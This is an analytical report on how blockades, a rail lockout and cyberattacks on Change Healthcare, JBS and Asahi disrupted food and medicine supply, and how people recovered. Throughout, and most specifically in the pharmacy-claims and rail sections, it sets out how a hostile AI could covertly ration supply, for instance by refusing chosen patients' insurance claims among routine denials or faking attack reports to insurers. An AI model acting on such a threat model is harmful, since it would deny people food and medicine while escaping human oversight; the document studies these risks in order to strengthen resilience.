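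Russia had more to recover, because its southern ports normally handle about 90% of its seaborne grain exports. Its wheat exports in September were an estimated 1 million tonnes, or 18% of the level a year earlier. By November Russian ports were shipping 2.6 million tonnes of all grains and pulses, about 40% of the previous November's total, according to BlackSeaNews' *Експорт зерна через Новоросійськ впав майже вдесятеро*. The September figure covers only wheat, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but exports were clearly recovering. Most of the improvement came from the Baltic ports, which handled 5.8 times as much as a year earlier. Terminals there switched from coal and fertiliser to grain, which trains brought from the south, but the extra Baltic shipments replaced only about a quarter of what the southern ports had lost.

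The Arctic route will add little to Russia's grain exports. *Russia Turns to the Arctic as Black Sea Grain Trade Stalls* (Good, 2026) reports that Murmansk has agreed to ship 600,000 tonnes by September 2027, or about 60,000 a month.

After four months of effort, a large state with its own railways and strong reasons to hurry had recovered to about two-fifths of normal. That is an m of 0.4 in the stock formula, and reaching it took far longer than the Iowa cooperative took to start writing paper tickets. People who know the job can replace lost software with pens and telephones, but replacing a lost sea route requires wagons, track and quays, which nobody can improvise in a week.

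### Forecasts and results

In September the Council on Foreign Relations' *Hunger on the Horizon* (2026) warned that the world was close to a crisis that could push millions of people into acute food insecurity. It blamed the Black Sea blockade combined with drought, El Niño and the conflict in the Middle East.

World prices have so far been much more stable than that. Wheat cost about 30% more in mid-August than a year earlier, but in November FAO's index of food prices was only 5.4% higher than in November 2025 and had fallen for two months in a row. Cereals were up 7.6%, and the overall index was 17.6% below its March 2022 peak, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Küresel gıda fiyatları kasımda üst üste ikinci ay geriledi*.

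The index can't show whether the warning was wrong, because it tracks export prices and doesn't measure who can afford them in Yemen, where importers cut their purchases of Russian wheat. It does show that the world as a whole has not run short. *UN Sees Global Wheat Trade Falling as Black Sea Shipments Slump* (Good, 2026) quotes FAO forecasts that cereal stocks will rise by 1.8% while trade shrinks by 3.3%. Much of the extra wheat is in Russia and Ukraine. Russian farmers have more than they can sell, and local prices have dropped. By late September, these farmers had sown 14% less winter grain than at the same point in 2025.

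A blockade therefore shifts the shortage, making food cheaper near the blocked port and more expensive everywhere else. It differs considerably from rationing because it hurts whoever has the least money, whatever their politics.

### How Canada's railways stopped and restarted

Canada's two main railways, Canadian National (CN) and Canadian Pacific Kansas City (CPKC), carry nearly all the grain that goes from the Prairies to port. On 22 August 2024, as the harvest was starting, both stopped together for the first time. Contract talks had failed, and the companies locked out about 9,300 engineers, conductors and other staff.

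The stoppage was short. On the first day the labour minister, Steven MacKinnon, directed the national labour board to impose binding arbitration, in which an outsider decides the contract. CN began running trains again on 23 August, the board ordered everyone back to work on the 24th, and CPKC restarted on the 26th. Together the railways move around 50 million tonnes of western grain a year, so four days with no trains would delay about half a million tonnes. The disruption lasted longer than the stoppage, because both companies had begun turning away some cargo before the deadline and then had a backlog to clear.

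Farmers could leave grain in their bins for four days without much harm. A stoppage of several weeks would have been more serious, since Canada has no second rail network and lorries can't haul that volume across the Rockies. Transport on the Prairies is about as concentrated as anywhere in the food trade. The stoppage ended because the people involved were willing to obey a legal order, which would not stop an intruder in the railways' computers.

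### Who got through

Iran tried to choose which ships could use the Strait of Hormuz. It set up a Persian Gulf Strait Authority with rules on passage. In August it blacklisted 45 tankers for breaking those rules and threatened any ship that transferred cargo to or from one of them. In November it added tugboats to the kinds of vessel it wanted out of the strait. The United States was also selective, patrolling a narrow corridor off Oman for ships trying to cross while enforcing a blockade against Iranian crude.

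The results were poor for a state with missiles, drones, patrol boats and a coastline on the strait. A Vortexa analyst quoted by MarineLink doubted in August that the new authority could enforce its list, and the tankers that went dark suggest why. A blockader that lets some ships pass and stops others has to identify them, and a crew can make that harder by switching off the ship's transponder. Iran held Farrell and Newman's two powers, to watch and to exclude, in unequal measure, since it could hit ships far more easily than it could tell them apart.

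Vladimir Putin said on 1 September that Russia had hit only a few ships in the Black Sea, all of them carrying arms to Ukraine, and had never made a mistake. *Reaping what they sow* (Epureanu and Mereminskaya, 2026) compares that claim with counts of the attacks. Ukraine's government recorded 57 attacks on civilian ships in July alone, and attackers on both sides struck more than 570 vessels in the Black Sea during 2026, killing at least 40 sailors. Even a precise campaign would probably have driven merchant ships out of the sea, because shipowners don't know which ships the attacker will target and insurers set premiums by area, whatever the cargo.

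Shipping permits were the most selective instrument in either war. On 28 October Russian authorities issued the first permits since 10 July for ships carrying export grain to leave the Sea of Azov, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Russia Issues First Grain Export Permits From Sea of Azov Since July* (2026). As with Russia's plant-health certificates, officials can pass one ship and hold back the next. An AI controlling the officials' computers could do the same only while harbour masters and coastguards acted on what their screens showed.

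### What software could do without force

Force closed the Black Sea, the threat of force and the insurers closed Hormuz, and a labour dispute stopped the Canadian trains. None of these required hacking, so they are weak evidence about what an AI could do with software alone. They still help show where software gives control over a route and where it doesn't.

An AI would have very little control over shipping through a strait. Jamming or faking satellite navigation signals makes a strait more dangerous, and gCaptain reports that such interference is already making ship counts at Hormuz less reliable. But officers can steer by radar, compass and landmarks, and tankers kept crossing despite the interference. It also affects every ship in the area, so an AI couldn't use it to cut off food to one port while letting it reach another.

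Ports depend more on computers, because terminals use them to book ships, find cargo and clear customs. Bulk grain is easier to handle without computers than containers are, because one cargo fills a whole hold and nobody has to find a particular box among thousands.

Insurance may be the easiest part of shipping for an AI to disrupt. Underwriters base cover on how dangerous they believe a route is, so an AI that could plant convincing reports of attacks might lead them to withdraw it for a while. The AI would have to sustain the deception with no wrecks or missing crews, while captains in the area reported no attacks. Governments can also insure ships themselves, as several did in both world wars.

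Railways look more vulnerable than straits, because a train can't move safely until a dispatcher gives it permission to enter the next stretch of track, and in most places that permission goes through software. When the software fails, railways stop their trains before working out what to do next. In October 2022, trains run by DSB, the Danish state operator, stood still for several hours because a subcontractor had shut down its servers after a cyberattack, and drivers relied on its app to look up speed limits. Dispatchers can instead read permissions over the radio for crews to write down, as they do every day on some quiet North American lines. A busy main line would carry far fewer trains this way, though grain trains could go first.

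Rail is also the only route here on which an intruder could use software to choose which shipments get through. A freight railway's computers record the sender, contents and destination of every wagon. An intruder could leave one mill's wheat in a siding and send the rest through, and it might take days for anyone to conclude that the delay was deliberate. A wagon also can't get past a block as a ship can, by switching off its transponder and passing at night. But the mill's manager can telephone the yard, and a crew that knows where the wagons are can couple them to a train.

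Ukraine's drone forces hit about 300 vessels between July and late September, and uncrewed boats and aircraft did much of the damage off Romania and Bulgaria in October. An AI that took command of such a fleet would have force as well as software, and could close a sea much as the two armies did. It would still need someone to build, fuel and launch the drones. The events of 2026 suggest it would stop nearly everyone's grain even if it meant to stop only some.

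## What happened when US prescription processing stopped

In February 2024, criminals stopped the approval of pharmacy insurance claims across much of the United States, even though the medicines were still on the shelves. Each claim names one patient and one drug, so control over approvals could be used much more selectively than a naval blockade, which can close a sea but is bad at separating one buyer's wheat from another's.

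### From the factory to the counter

Three wholesalers, McKesson, Cencora and Cardinal Health, distribute more than 96% of American prescription medicines, according to Fein (2026), an economist who writes the trade blog Drug Channels. Morningstar's *Drug Distribution Industry Trends* gives them over 90% of the market by revenue. Even on the lower figure, the HHI can't be below 2,700, its value if the three had 30% each:

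3 × 30² = 2,700

American river grain terminals scored 1,535 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. If one of three equal wholesalers stopped, the other two would each have to deliver 50% more. A pharmacy can change wholesaler, but Morningstar says switching takes a lot of time, money and effort.

In Germany, by contrast, pharmacists own two of the largest wholesalers, Noweda and Sanacorp, as cooperatives. German law sets the patient's share by a formula based on the drug's price, so pharmacists can calculate it without asking the insurer and send the bill later. Electronic prescriptions rely on a central server, but doctors can write prescriptions on paper when it fails.

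In the United States, the patient's share of a prescription's price depends on the insurance plan, and the pharmacy can get that amount only from the plan's computers. The pharmacy sends the claim to a switch, a company that routes it to the right payer. A pharmacy benefit manager (PBM), which runs drug coverage for insurers and employers, usually represents the payer. The PBM's system rejects the claim or approves it and sets the copay, the amount the patient owes. Three PBMs processed 80% of prescription claims in 2025, according to *The Top Pharmacy Benefit Managers of 2025* (Fein, 2026).

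The switches were even more concentrated. Bonner and Diamond (2024), in *Burden of Change Healthcare cyberattack fell on pharmacists. But it shouldn’t have*, cite estimates that Change Healthcare and RelayHealth together controlled over 95% of pharmacy switching, which implies an HHI of at least about 4,500. McKesson owns RelayHealth, so the same group delivers a large share of medicines and routes a large share of claims.

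### The attack of 21 February 2024

Change Healthcare belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the country's largest health insurer and Optum Rx, one of the three big PBMs. Change handled 15 billion transactions a year, or about 41 million a day, according to the American Hospital Association's survey report *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals’ Finances* (2024). These included pharmacy claims, checks of patients' insurance and payments to doctors.

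A ransomware group known as ALPHV or BlackCat entered Change's network on 12 February with stolen login details and encrypted its systems nine days later. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, told a Senate committee that staff immediately cut every connection to Change's data centres because they did not yet know how the intruders had got in (*Testimony of Andrew Witty*, 2024). He said the attack never spread beyond Change.

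Much of the outage was therefore deliberate. UnitedHealth also shut down claims processing at Optum Rx as a precaution, and Bonner and Diamond report that this alone left pharmacies without real-time processing for more than 20% of their business. The AHA advised hospitals to disconnect from affected applications, and several health systems did. An intruder can evidently stop far more than it has broken into, because the owners of connected systems will switch them off or cut the links, but it can't control who this harms.

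When prescription processing stopped, staff at Moose Pharmacy in Monroe, North Carolina, assumed it was an ordinary glitch and told waiting patients that processing would resume soon. They had no confirmation of an attack until 23 February.

Pharmacists still had the medicines, but without an insurer's reply they couldn't tell whether the plan covered the drug, what the patient owed or whether the pharmacy would be reimbursed. A pharmacists' association official compared the situation to a grocery store that can't route a debit card payment to the card's issuer. Fuel cards and prepayment electricity meters are similar approval systems.

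Payment delays matter because pharmacies hold little cash. They buy stock shortly before they expect to dispense it and rely on prompt reimbursement to pay the wholesaler. A delay of a few days can force a pharmacy to borrow money and pay interest, and a long delay can bankrupt it. If approvals stop for long enough, pharmacies can no longer afford new stock, and the paperwork failure causes a shortage of medicine.

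### How the service came back

Witty decided to pay the ransom, but UnitedHealth's engineers still had to rebuild Change's systems from scratch, including the data centre network, and replace thousands of laptops.

On 1 March, Change launched its first big replacement, a new copy of its electronic prescribing service for pharmacies, after testing it with software vendors and retail chains. The version for doctors remained offline, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Change Healthcare offers funding program, prescribing workaround after cyberattack*. Witty testified that by 7 March, 99% of the pharmacies that had used Change before the attack could process claims again. On 13 March, UnitedHealth announced that claim volume was back to more than 99% of its earlier level, though some pharmacies were still offline (Leo, 2024, *UnitedHealth says its unit Change Healthcare’s pharmacy network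 back online*).

Pharmacists disputed these figures. Anderson (2024), the head of the chain pharmacies' association, wrote in *Examining The Change Healthcare Cyberattack* that his members could not confirm the 99% figure. He also recalled that UnitedHealth had announced on 26 February, five days after the attack, that every pharmacy had a workaround, while pharmacies were reporting the opposite.

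Both sides may have described the same weeks accurately. A pharmacy that could send an ordinary claim to a PBM presumably counted as restored, even if other claims still failed. For nearly five weeks, pharmacies could not bill Medicare Part B, which covers vaccines and diabetes supplies for older people. Billing for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, failed in six states for nearly six weeks. Drug manufacturers' discount coupons were still causing problems on 1 May.

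Most pharmacies could send ordinary claims again after about two weeks, but the last services were expected to take most of a year to restore. On 16 April a UnitedHealth executive told investors that pharmacy claims and payment functions were at 80%, and BenefitsPRO (2024) reported that the company did not expect full service until 2025. That summer, Senator Ron Wyden's office was still asking UnitedHealth for a list of services it had not yet restored.

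### Rival switches, credit and cash

The most effective workaround was other software. UnitedHealth redirected traffic to Change's competitors, and RelayHealth and a smaller rival, RedSail, took on much of it. Hobbs Pharmacy in Florida had a backup connection and kept processing its regular claims. Pharmacies without one waited weeks for a new connection or for Change to return. *Monitoring the Cyberattack* (2024), from the health data firm IQVIA, repeats UnitedHealth's statements that about 90% of pharmacies had an electronic workaround and the remaining 10% worked offline.

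That good result is little evidence of how well manual fallback works. Most prescriptions that got through did so because the criminals had attacked only one of the two big switches. The head of the American Pharmacists Association wrote that a simultaneous attack on RelayHealth, the other switch, could have been catastrophic. An AI trying to keep control of the supply would have good reason to attack both, which criminals seeking a ransom did not need to do.

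The manual part of the response consisted mostly of pharmacists supplying medicine on credit. UnitedHealth first said the outage would last only the weekend, so many pharmacies handed out 72-hour emergency supplies, which most state laws allow. When the outage continued, they had to choose between supplying a full month's medicine on credit and asking patients for cash, which they could refund, minus the copay, once claims worked again. ReNue Apothecary in Texas supplied HIV medicines even though coupons weren't working and payment wasn't guaranteed. In mid-April, it still had 900 vaccine claims stuck.

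By 26 April UnitedHealth had also advanced more than $6.5 billion to hospitals, doctors and other providers in early payments and interest-free loans. Optum Rx promised not to audit claims from the outage. After an audit, a PBM can take back a payment months later over a paperwork error. Few if any other PBMs made the same promise.

Paper claims were the least effective workaround. Doctors who answered *Change Healthcare cyberattack impact* (2024), an American Medical Association survey, described insurers that took four weeks to process a paper claim and then refused it for any mistake. Changing to another clearinghouse, the medical-claims equivalent of a pharmacy switch, did not solve the problem either, and one practice that did so received 9,000 denials.

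All this credit depended on the belief that the outage would end soon and somebody would pay. If an adversary had kept breaking the repairs, pharmacists would have stopped lending once their own money ran out, probably within weeks for the smaller shops. The government could prevent that by guaranteeing payment. Anderson proposed an emergency billing scheme modelled on an existing federal programme, the Emergency Prescription Assistance Program. With guaranteed payment, a pharmacist would need only the prescription and a written record of what the patient received. Congress and health officials could agree the terms in advance, and the guarantee would be much cheaper than a second switching network.

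### Who was left out

Exclusive contracts caused much of the disruption. Change was the only switch for at least 40 health plans and for many coupon and charity programmes, so even a pharmacy with a working backup couldn't bill them. A patient could also be refused at a pharmacy that had never used Change if the PBM processing the claim relied on it.

People on expensive medicines suffered most. Ashley Moose, the manager of the North Carolina pharmacy, said most of her patients who used coupons for diabetes and heart-rhythm drugs couldn't afford the drugs without them. *How the Change Healthcare hack affected patient care*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that a hospital technology executive told Congress in April about chemotherapy patients searching for a way to pay. *Something to Talk About* (2026), a study of Facebook and Reddit discussions of healthcare ransomware, also describes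 how pharmacies couldn't verify insurance, so patients had to pay the full price and some suddenly couldn't afford their medicines.

The outage therefore affected some patients more than others, depending on their insurance contracts and wealth, but the attackers did not choose those criteria. A patient with a prescription for a cheap antibiotic and the cash to pay for it would hardly have noticed.

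### How many prescriptions were lost?

IQVIA's dispensing data are the best evidence of what happened. Most of the data come directly from pharmacies, so IQVIA could still count prescriptions while the switch was down.

| Week ending (2024) | Change in total prescriptions from the week before | Share of retail prescriptions paid in cash |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February (before the attack) | −2.8% | 3.3% |
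| 23 February | −1.2% | 3.8% |
| 1 March | +2.9% | 3.8% |
| 8 March | +0.7% | 3.7% |
| 15 March | −1.8% | 3.5% |

Prescription volumes held roughly steady after the attack. When the weekly changes are chained together, the four weeks from the attack onwards averaged about 1% more prescriptions than the last week before the attack, and about 2% fewer than the week before that. IQVIA concludes that volumes followed the usual seasonal pattern. The share of prescriptions paid for in cash rose by half a percentage point, or one prescription in 200, and IQVIA attributes the increase mainly to cheap generic drugs for short illnesses such as infections.

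The figures rule out a 10% loss of prescriptions, and probably a 5% loss. They can't rule out a 1% loss, which would be too small to distinguish from normal weekly variation. American pharmacies fill 6.7 billion prescriptions a year, according to Anderson, so 1% of four weeks' prescriptions is about 5 million.

National totals also do not show which prescriptions were lost and which were only late. A patient who went without insulin for ten days and then collected it counts the same as one who collected it on time, and a 72-hour supply followed by a full one may count twice. Answering the question properly would require records that follow individual patients through February and March, and a comparison group whose pharmacies and insurers did not depend on Change.

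Medical claims data could easily mislead readers about how much care patients received. IQVIA recorded roughly a fifth fewer claims in the week of the attack, and claims for heart attacks dropped sharply. People do not postpone heart attacks, so IQVIA reasonably concluded that it was missing records and that hospitals were still treating the patients.

The outage looks much worse in the surveys. The American Hospital Association invited all US hospitals to respond between 9 and 12 March, and nearly 1,000 did.

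- 74% reported a direct effect on patient care, and nearly 40% said patients had trouble getting care because insurers' authorisations were late.
- 81% called their workarounds only somewhat successful, and another 11% called them unsuccessful.
- 67% found it difficult or very difficult to change clearinghouse.

Hospitals with problems were probably more likely to reply, and the AHA was pressing for government help at the time. The 74% is also a share of hospitals, not patients. A hospital could answer yes whether three patients or three hundred waited for an authorisation, so the result is compatible with IQVIA's flat totals. The AHA's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness* has since reported that 60% of hospitals in the survey needed two weeks to three months to return to normal after Change was fully restored. This must have been a forecast,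 because Change was far from fully restored when the hospitals answered.

The AMA used convenience samples, meaning it took answers from whoever chose to respond. Over 1,400 people answered its first survey, from 26 March to 3 April, and over 590 answered the follow-up, from 19 to 24 April. Most worked in practices with ten or fewer doctors. In the follow-up, 25% said their patients still had difficulty getting prescriptions filled. That figure is a share of practices, not patients, and the surveys can't show a trend because the respondents differed between rounds. But they do show that some patients still had difficulty getting prescriptions filled after the announcements that the pharmacy network was back.

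One doctor in the first survey described a patient who couldn't pay the cash price for her biological medicine, went two months without it, and had a bad flare of her disease. The survey closed six weeks after the attack, so either the gap in her treatment began before the attack or the doctor rounded up its length.

A third group, the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA) and the research firm Eliciting Insights, surveyed 137 health system finance executives between 22 and 29 April for *Change Healthcare Impact* (2024). They asked about patient care, and asked systems that run pharmacies a separate question about claims networks. Finance executives can readily report unpaid bills, but they are poorly placed to count patients who left without their medicine.

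### When a refusal looks normal

The outage was a poor demonstration of how supply could be restricted selectively, because everyone knew the computers were down and pharmacists acted accordingly. Ordinary insurance refusals better show how much the approval step can affect one person's access to medicine.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins and the American Enterprise Institute studied more than 2 million attempts to fill prescriptions for brand-name drugs with no generic version. Insurers rejected 40.7% of first attempts in 2024, up from 24.3% in 2018. Over the whole period, patients got the rejected drug within 90 days in only 38.6% of cases, according to *Brand-name drug denials surge* in Becker's Hospital Review. Some of the others received a different drug of the same type, and some refusals were no doubt justified. Even so, a rejection message kept most of these patients from the rejected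 drug for at least three months, while a national outage barely changed the total number of prescriptions.

The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because IQVIA counted all drugs and most are cheap generics. But the difference in behaviour makes sense. Pharmacists had good reason to think the insurer would eventually pay for drugs dispensed during the outage, but not for a drug whose claim it had already refused.

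An AI in control of a large PBM's systems could therefore refuse claims for chosen people and hide those refusals among millions of routine ones. Each claim already identifies the patient, so the AI would need no new records or equipment. This is about as selective as control over supply can be. Two-fifths of first claims for these drugs already fail, so a pharmacist would see nothing odd in another refusal.

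Refusing insurance claims would work best against a few people who need expensive drugs. Anyone can pay cash for a cheap generic, and a doctor can phone the insurer, where a human might overrule the computer. If the AI refused claims from a whole town or political party, patients and pharmacists would soon notice the pattern by talking to each other. Pharmacists could then go back to dispensing on trust, though it would again be unclear who would pay.

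### Can missing tracing data stop a shipment?

A second approval system now operates further up the supply chain. The Drug Supply Chain Security Act, passed in 2013 to keep counterfeit and stolen medicines out of pharmacies, requires sellers to pass on data identifying the product, the seller and the buyer whenever a prescription drug changes owner. Under the U.S. Code, a wholesaler "shall not accept ownership of a product unless" the previous owner provides this data, and a similar rule binds pharmacies. Missing data can therefore legally stop a shipment even when the drugs have arrived and nobody doubts that they are genuine.

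Paper records were once enough, but since November 2023 the law has required secure electronic data for every drug package. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) postponed the practical deadlines because many companies weren't ready. In 2024 wholesalers warned that incomplete systems could stop the movement of drugs, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

| Who must comply | FDA exemption ended or ends |
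|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers | 27 May 2025 |
| Wholesalers | 27 August 2025 |
| Larger pharmacies | 27 November 2025 |
| Pharmacy companies with 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians | 27 November 2027 |

Manufacturers and most wholesalers met their deadlines without major trouble. The FDA extended the small pharmacies' exemption by a year in August 2026, and the exemption also covers the companies that sell to them, according to ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief*. Exempt businesses may keep using their current methods in the meantime, but they must still meet older duties, such as buying only from licensed suppliers.

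Large wholesalers report that about 2% of the goods they receive, more than 60 million units, arrive without usable data, according to Pharmaceutical Outsourcing's *Why DSCSA Compliance in 2026 Hinges on Execution, Not Implementation*. Wholesalers evidently cope with this every day. If an intruder corrupted the data for half of all deliveries, staff would have to chase suppliers for corrections on a scale they have never attempted.

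The tracing system has no central computer that approves every sale, which makes it harder to take over than a claims switch. But the big wholesalers carry much of the data as well as the goods. Even when a manufacturer ships straight to a pharmacy, most pharmacies prefer to receive the tracing data through their wholesaler, according to Cencora's *DSCSA Drop Shipments* (2026). The law also lets a pharmacy pay a wholesaler to keep its records. An intruder in one wholesaler's systems might therefore hold up both deliveries and data. It could target a particular pharmacy but not a particular patient, because the tracing data stop at the pharmacy.

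The exceptions to the tracing rules are fairly generous. Medicines can be given to patients on prescription without tracing data. One pharmacy may also sell to another without it to fill an identified patient's prescription, but not to build up stock. Hospitals under common control can move medicines among themselves, and the rules don't cover intravenous fluids, medical gases or blood for transfusion. Companies can also ask the FDA for a waiver because of economic hardship or a medical emergency, though FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* says they should keep trying to comply while they wait for an answer.

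The broadest exception to the tracing requirement covers distribution for emergency medical reasons, including a declared public health emergency, but not an ordinary drug shortage. If a cyberattack corrupted the tracing data nationwide, the health secretary could declare an emergency, and wholesalers could lawfully ship drugs without the data. Their staff would still need a way to record boxes coming in and going out if the warehouse software could not accept deliveries without it.

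## How food factories resumed after cyberattacks

Food factories also need working records to release goods they have already made. A brewery's tanks, pumps and bottling lines may still run when the office computers fail, but staff no longer know who ordered beer, how much to load on each lorry or whom to bill, so beer piles up until the lines have to stop. Something similar happened after a cyberattack on Asahi, Japan's largest brewer, in September 2025. According to Drinks Intel, the attackers did not directly hit its production systems, but many of its breweries stopped because the company could not process or ship orders.

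Meat plants have further reasons to stop. Each box of beef needs a label with its weight, date and batch number, which the printer usually gets from a database. Traceability records link each batch to the animals it came from and the customers who received it, so the company can recall it if somebody falls ill. Staff who trust their employer may wait a week or two for late wages, but farmers are less likely to wait for payment, and American law requires meatpackers to pay promptly for livestock.

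Companies also stop their own plants to contain an attack, much as UnitedHealth cut its links to Change Healthcare. The meatpacker JBS shut down all its systems in 2021, and Asahi disconnected a network of about 300 sites.

### Concentration in American meatpacking

Cattle slaughter is far more concentrated than grain trading. The table shows the four largest firms' share of American slaughter (CR4), from the U.S. Department of Agriculture's report *Packers and Stockyards Division* (2024). Steers and heifers are the younger cattle that provide most beef.

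| Animals | CR4, 2019 | CR4, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Steers and heifers | 85% | 81% |
| Cows and bulls | 50% | 47% |
| Hogs | 67% | 65% |
| Broiler chickens (by weight) | 53% | 55% |

The four largest beef packers bought 36% of steers and heifers in 1980 and 81% in 1995, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. Their share later fell from 85% to 81%, which USDA thinks was probably because the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted the biggest plants. An 81% share implies a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, of at least 1,640 (4 × 20.25²), and more if the four firms are unequal. The four largest wheat traders, by comparison, sell about 21% of the world's traded wheat.

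Slaughter is also concentrated in a few plants. In 2025, 11 plants handled 47.3% of American cattle slaughter, according to Drovers' *Beef Packing Industry 2025*. The 15 largest hog plants handled 65% of hog slaughter, according to RFD-TV's *USDA Reports Reduced Red Meat Output in 2025*. The 11 cattle plants average about 4.3% each, so a fire at one would remove roughly that share of national capacity. An attack on a company's shared computers can remove several times as much, because it can stop all of that company's plants at once.

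### How JBS reopened in four days

The Brazilian company JBS is the world's largest meatpacker. On Sunday 30 May 2021 it discovered that the ransomware group REvil had attacked servers supporting its North American and Australian operations. By Tuesday all nine of its American beef plants had closed, though its American pork plants kept working, according to Western Ag Network's *JBS Shutters U.S. Plants in Response to Cyber Attacks* (2021). Estimates of the nine plants' share of American beef range from about a fifth to nearly a quarter.

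The best record of the recovery is daily cattle slaughter, which James Mitchell, a livestock economist at the University of Arkansas, tracked in *JBS Cyber Attack and Cattle Slaughter Update*.

| Date (2021) | Events at JBS | Cattle slaughter, all US firms |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 30 May | Finds the attack and shuts down its systems | |
| Monday 31 May | Announces that its backup servers are safe | Public holiday |
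| Tuesday 1 June | All nine US beef plants closed | 22% below the week before |
| Wednesday 2 June | Recovery under way | 13% below the week before |
| Thursday 3 June | All plants working | Same as the previous two weeks |
| Saturday 5 June | Making up lost production | 26% above the Saturday two weeks before |

On Tuesday the national total fell by about as much as JBS normally contributes, so other meatpackers made up little or none of the loss that day. The government had asked them to take on extra work where they could, according to USDA's *Statement from the U.S. Department of Agriculture on JBS USA Ransomware Attack* (2021). To replace a fifth of national output, the other meatpackers would have had to slaughter 25% more animals.

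Such a short stoppage posed little risk to shoppers. With slaughter at 78% of normal, a five-day stock of beef in warehouses and shops would have covered the shortfall for about 23 days (5 / 0.22).

JBS USA announced that it had lost less than one day's production, but its loss of beef appears to have been larger. US slaughterhouses killed 27,000 fewer cattle on Tuesday and perhaps 16,000 fewer on Wednesday, or about 43,000 in total. If JBS accounts for between a fifth and a quarter of US cattle slaughter, it normally kills between 24,000 and 30,000 a day, so it lost roughly one and a half to two days of beef production. The company's figure could still be right, because it also included chicken and pork.

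The plants resumed because JBS restored its computers, so the case is poor evidence that people can run a slaughterhouse on paper. The company had encrypted backups that the attackers had not infected, and it restored its systems starting with those that production needed. It also said the criminals never reached its core systems. Polansek (2021) reported that some meat buyers and market analysts had expected a slower recovery.

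JBS still paid REvil $11 million, about half of the group's first demand of $22.5 million. Most of its plants were already running by then, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Supplemental Memo on Committee's Investigation into Ransomware* (2021). JBS said it had its data and could run the plants, but paid to avoid unforeseen problems and to keep stolen files from getting out. REvil never supplied the promised proof that it had destroyed its copies of the files.

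### How Asahi sold beer by fax

Asahi took about four months to recover, and its staff handled orders by hand for the first two, so its case is a much better test of manual fallback. According to Asahi's *Measures to Prevent Recurrence of System Disruption by a Cyberattack* (2026), the intruder had entered the network about ten days before the ransomware ran and had gained administrator privileges in the main data centre. Isolating that data centre stopped the attack from spreading but also cut staff off from every business system in it.

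| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | Systems fail at about 7 a.m.; Asahi cuts the network at about 11 a.m. and suspends orders and shipments in Japan |
| 1 October | Staff start processing orders by hand |
| 2 October | All six breweries and two of seven soft-drink plants partly restart |
| 3 October | Soft-drink shipments resume |
| 15 October | Planned return of 16 more products |
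| 2–3 December | Electronic ordering resumes |
| February 2026 | Delivery times return to normal |

Matsuyama and Hasebe (2025) reported in *Asahi Resumes Beer Supplies in Japan After Crippling Hack* that most of Asahi's 30 Japanese plants had stopped for a time. The reopened breweries at first made only Super Dry, the company's best-selling beer.

Asahi's customers ordered in person, by telephone and by fax. One alcohol wholesaler wrote his orders by hand and received a fax when the lorries were ready to leave the factory, according to the BBC's *How hackers forced brewing giant Asahi back to pen and paper*. In October he was getting only 10 to 20% of his usual supply.

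Asahi as a whole did much better than that. *Asahi reports double-digit sales declines after cyberattack* (Best, 2025) reported that its beer revenue in October was more than 90% of the previous October's. Insurance Journal (2025) quoted a spokesperson as saying that shipments were at 10% of normal, which is hard to reconcile with that revenue. Best more plausibly reported that Asahi was shipping about 10% of its former range of beer products, mostly the popular ones.

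Cutting the product range probably made the paper system workable. A clerk can take a telephone order for 40 cases of Super Dry in a minute, and warehouse staff can count one product by eye. With hundreds of products in different sizes, staff would have far more lines to copy and far more chances to load the wrong pallet. A factory could prepare for losing its computers by choosing in advance which few products it would keep supplying.

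Asahi published monthly revenue instead of weekly output, apart from one figure for the end of October.

| Revenue compared with a year earlier | Beer | Soft drinks | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Over 90% | About 60% (about 80% in the last week) | Under 80% |
| October to December 2025 | Low 80s | About 70% | About 90% |

The beer figures got worse after October. Beer's figure for the whole quarter was in the low 80s, so if the three months normally bring in similar revenue, it must have averaged between the mid-70s and 80% in November and December. Soft drinks improved to about 75% and food to about 95%.

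One likely reason is demand for Christmas and year-end parties. Insurance Journal reported that December is normally the strongest month for beer, with about 12% of annual Super Dry sales, almost 50% more than an average month. Clerks who can only just handle an ordinary month's orders will fall behind in December, even if they have become faster. Electronic ordering returned early that month, but only for 107 products from the beer business, 350 soft drinks and 944 foods.

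Lost customers are another possible reason. Kirin, a rival brewer, sold 19% more beer in October than a year earlier, and competitors were replacing Asahi's taps in bars with their own. *Asahi domestic beer sales remain under pressure* (Best, 2026) reports that Asahi's beer sales were still down 11% in January, when its food sales had begun to grow again. Some of that shortfall probably came from bars that had switched brands and had no plans to switch back.

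Beer remained available in Japan, but Asahi's rivals had limited room to increase supply. Kirin and Suntory both adjusted shipments of some products to cope with the extra demand. A Tokyo bar that relied on one Asahi beer for 80% of its sales ran out within a week and switched to other brands.

### Who came first when supplies were short

Asahi's food business prioritised infant formula and baby food, since parents can't easily replace them. A restaurant manager in Tokyo suspected that wholesalers were also favouring their bigger customers. People were therefore limiting supply selectively by telephone and fax, which was possible because each order named the customer.

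An intruder inside a working ordering system could make similar choices without anyone's agreement. It could deprive a wholesaler or a supermarket chain more easily than a household, because a factory's records rarely show who eats the food. To leave a large buyer of American beef without another supplier, it would also need to control several of the big four meatpackers. They are separate companies, and JBS's rivals kept working while its plants were closed.

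### Attacks that broke or disrupted refrigeration

In 2026, an intruder ruined the refrigeration compressors at an Israeli food producer and locked the operators out of the central controls. Backups could not fix the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week on the repair, according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how*. The replacement compressors did not match the old ones, so the engineers had to rework the whole system and refill it with refrigerant gas. Profero, the security firm that handled the response, blamed a group directed by the Iranian state.

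Such damage is rare. The security firm Kaspersky listed the attack among about 40 on industrial organisations in its summary of the second quarter of 2026, and only a handful reached machinery. Help Net Security attributes the small number to attackers' lack of engineering knowledge, which AI could help to supply.

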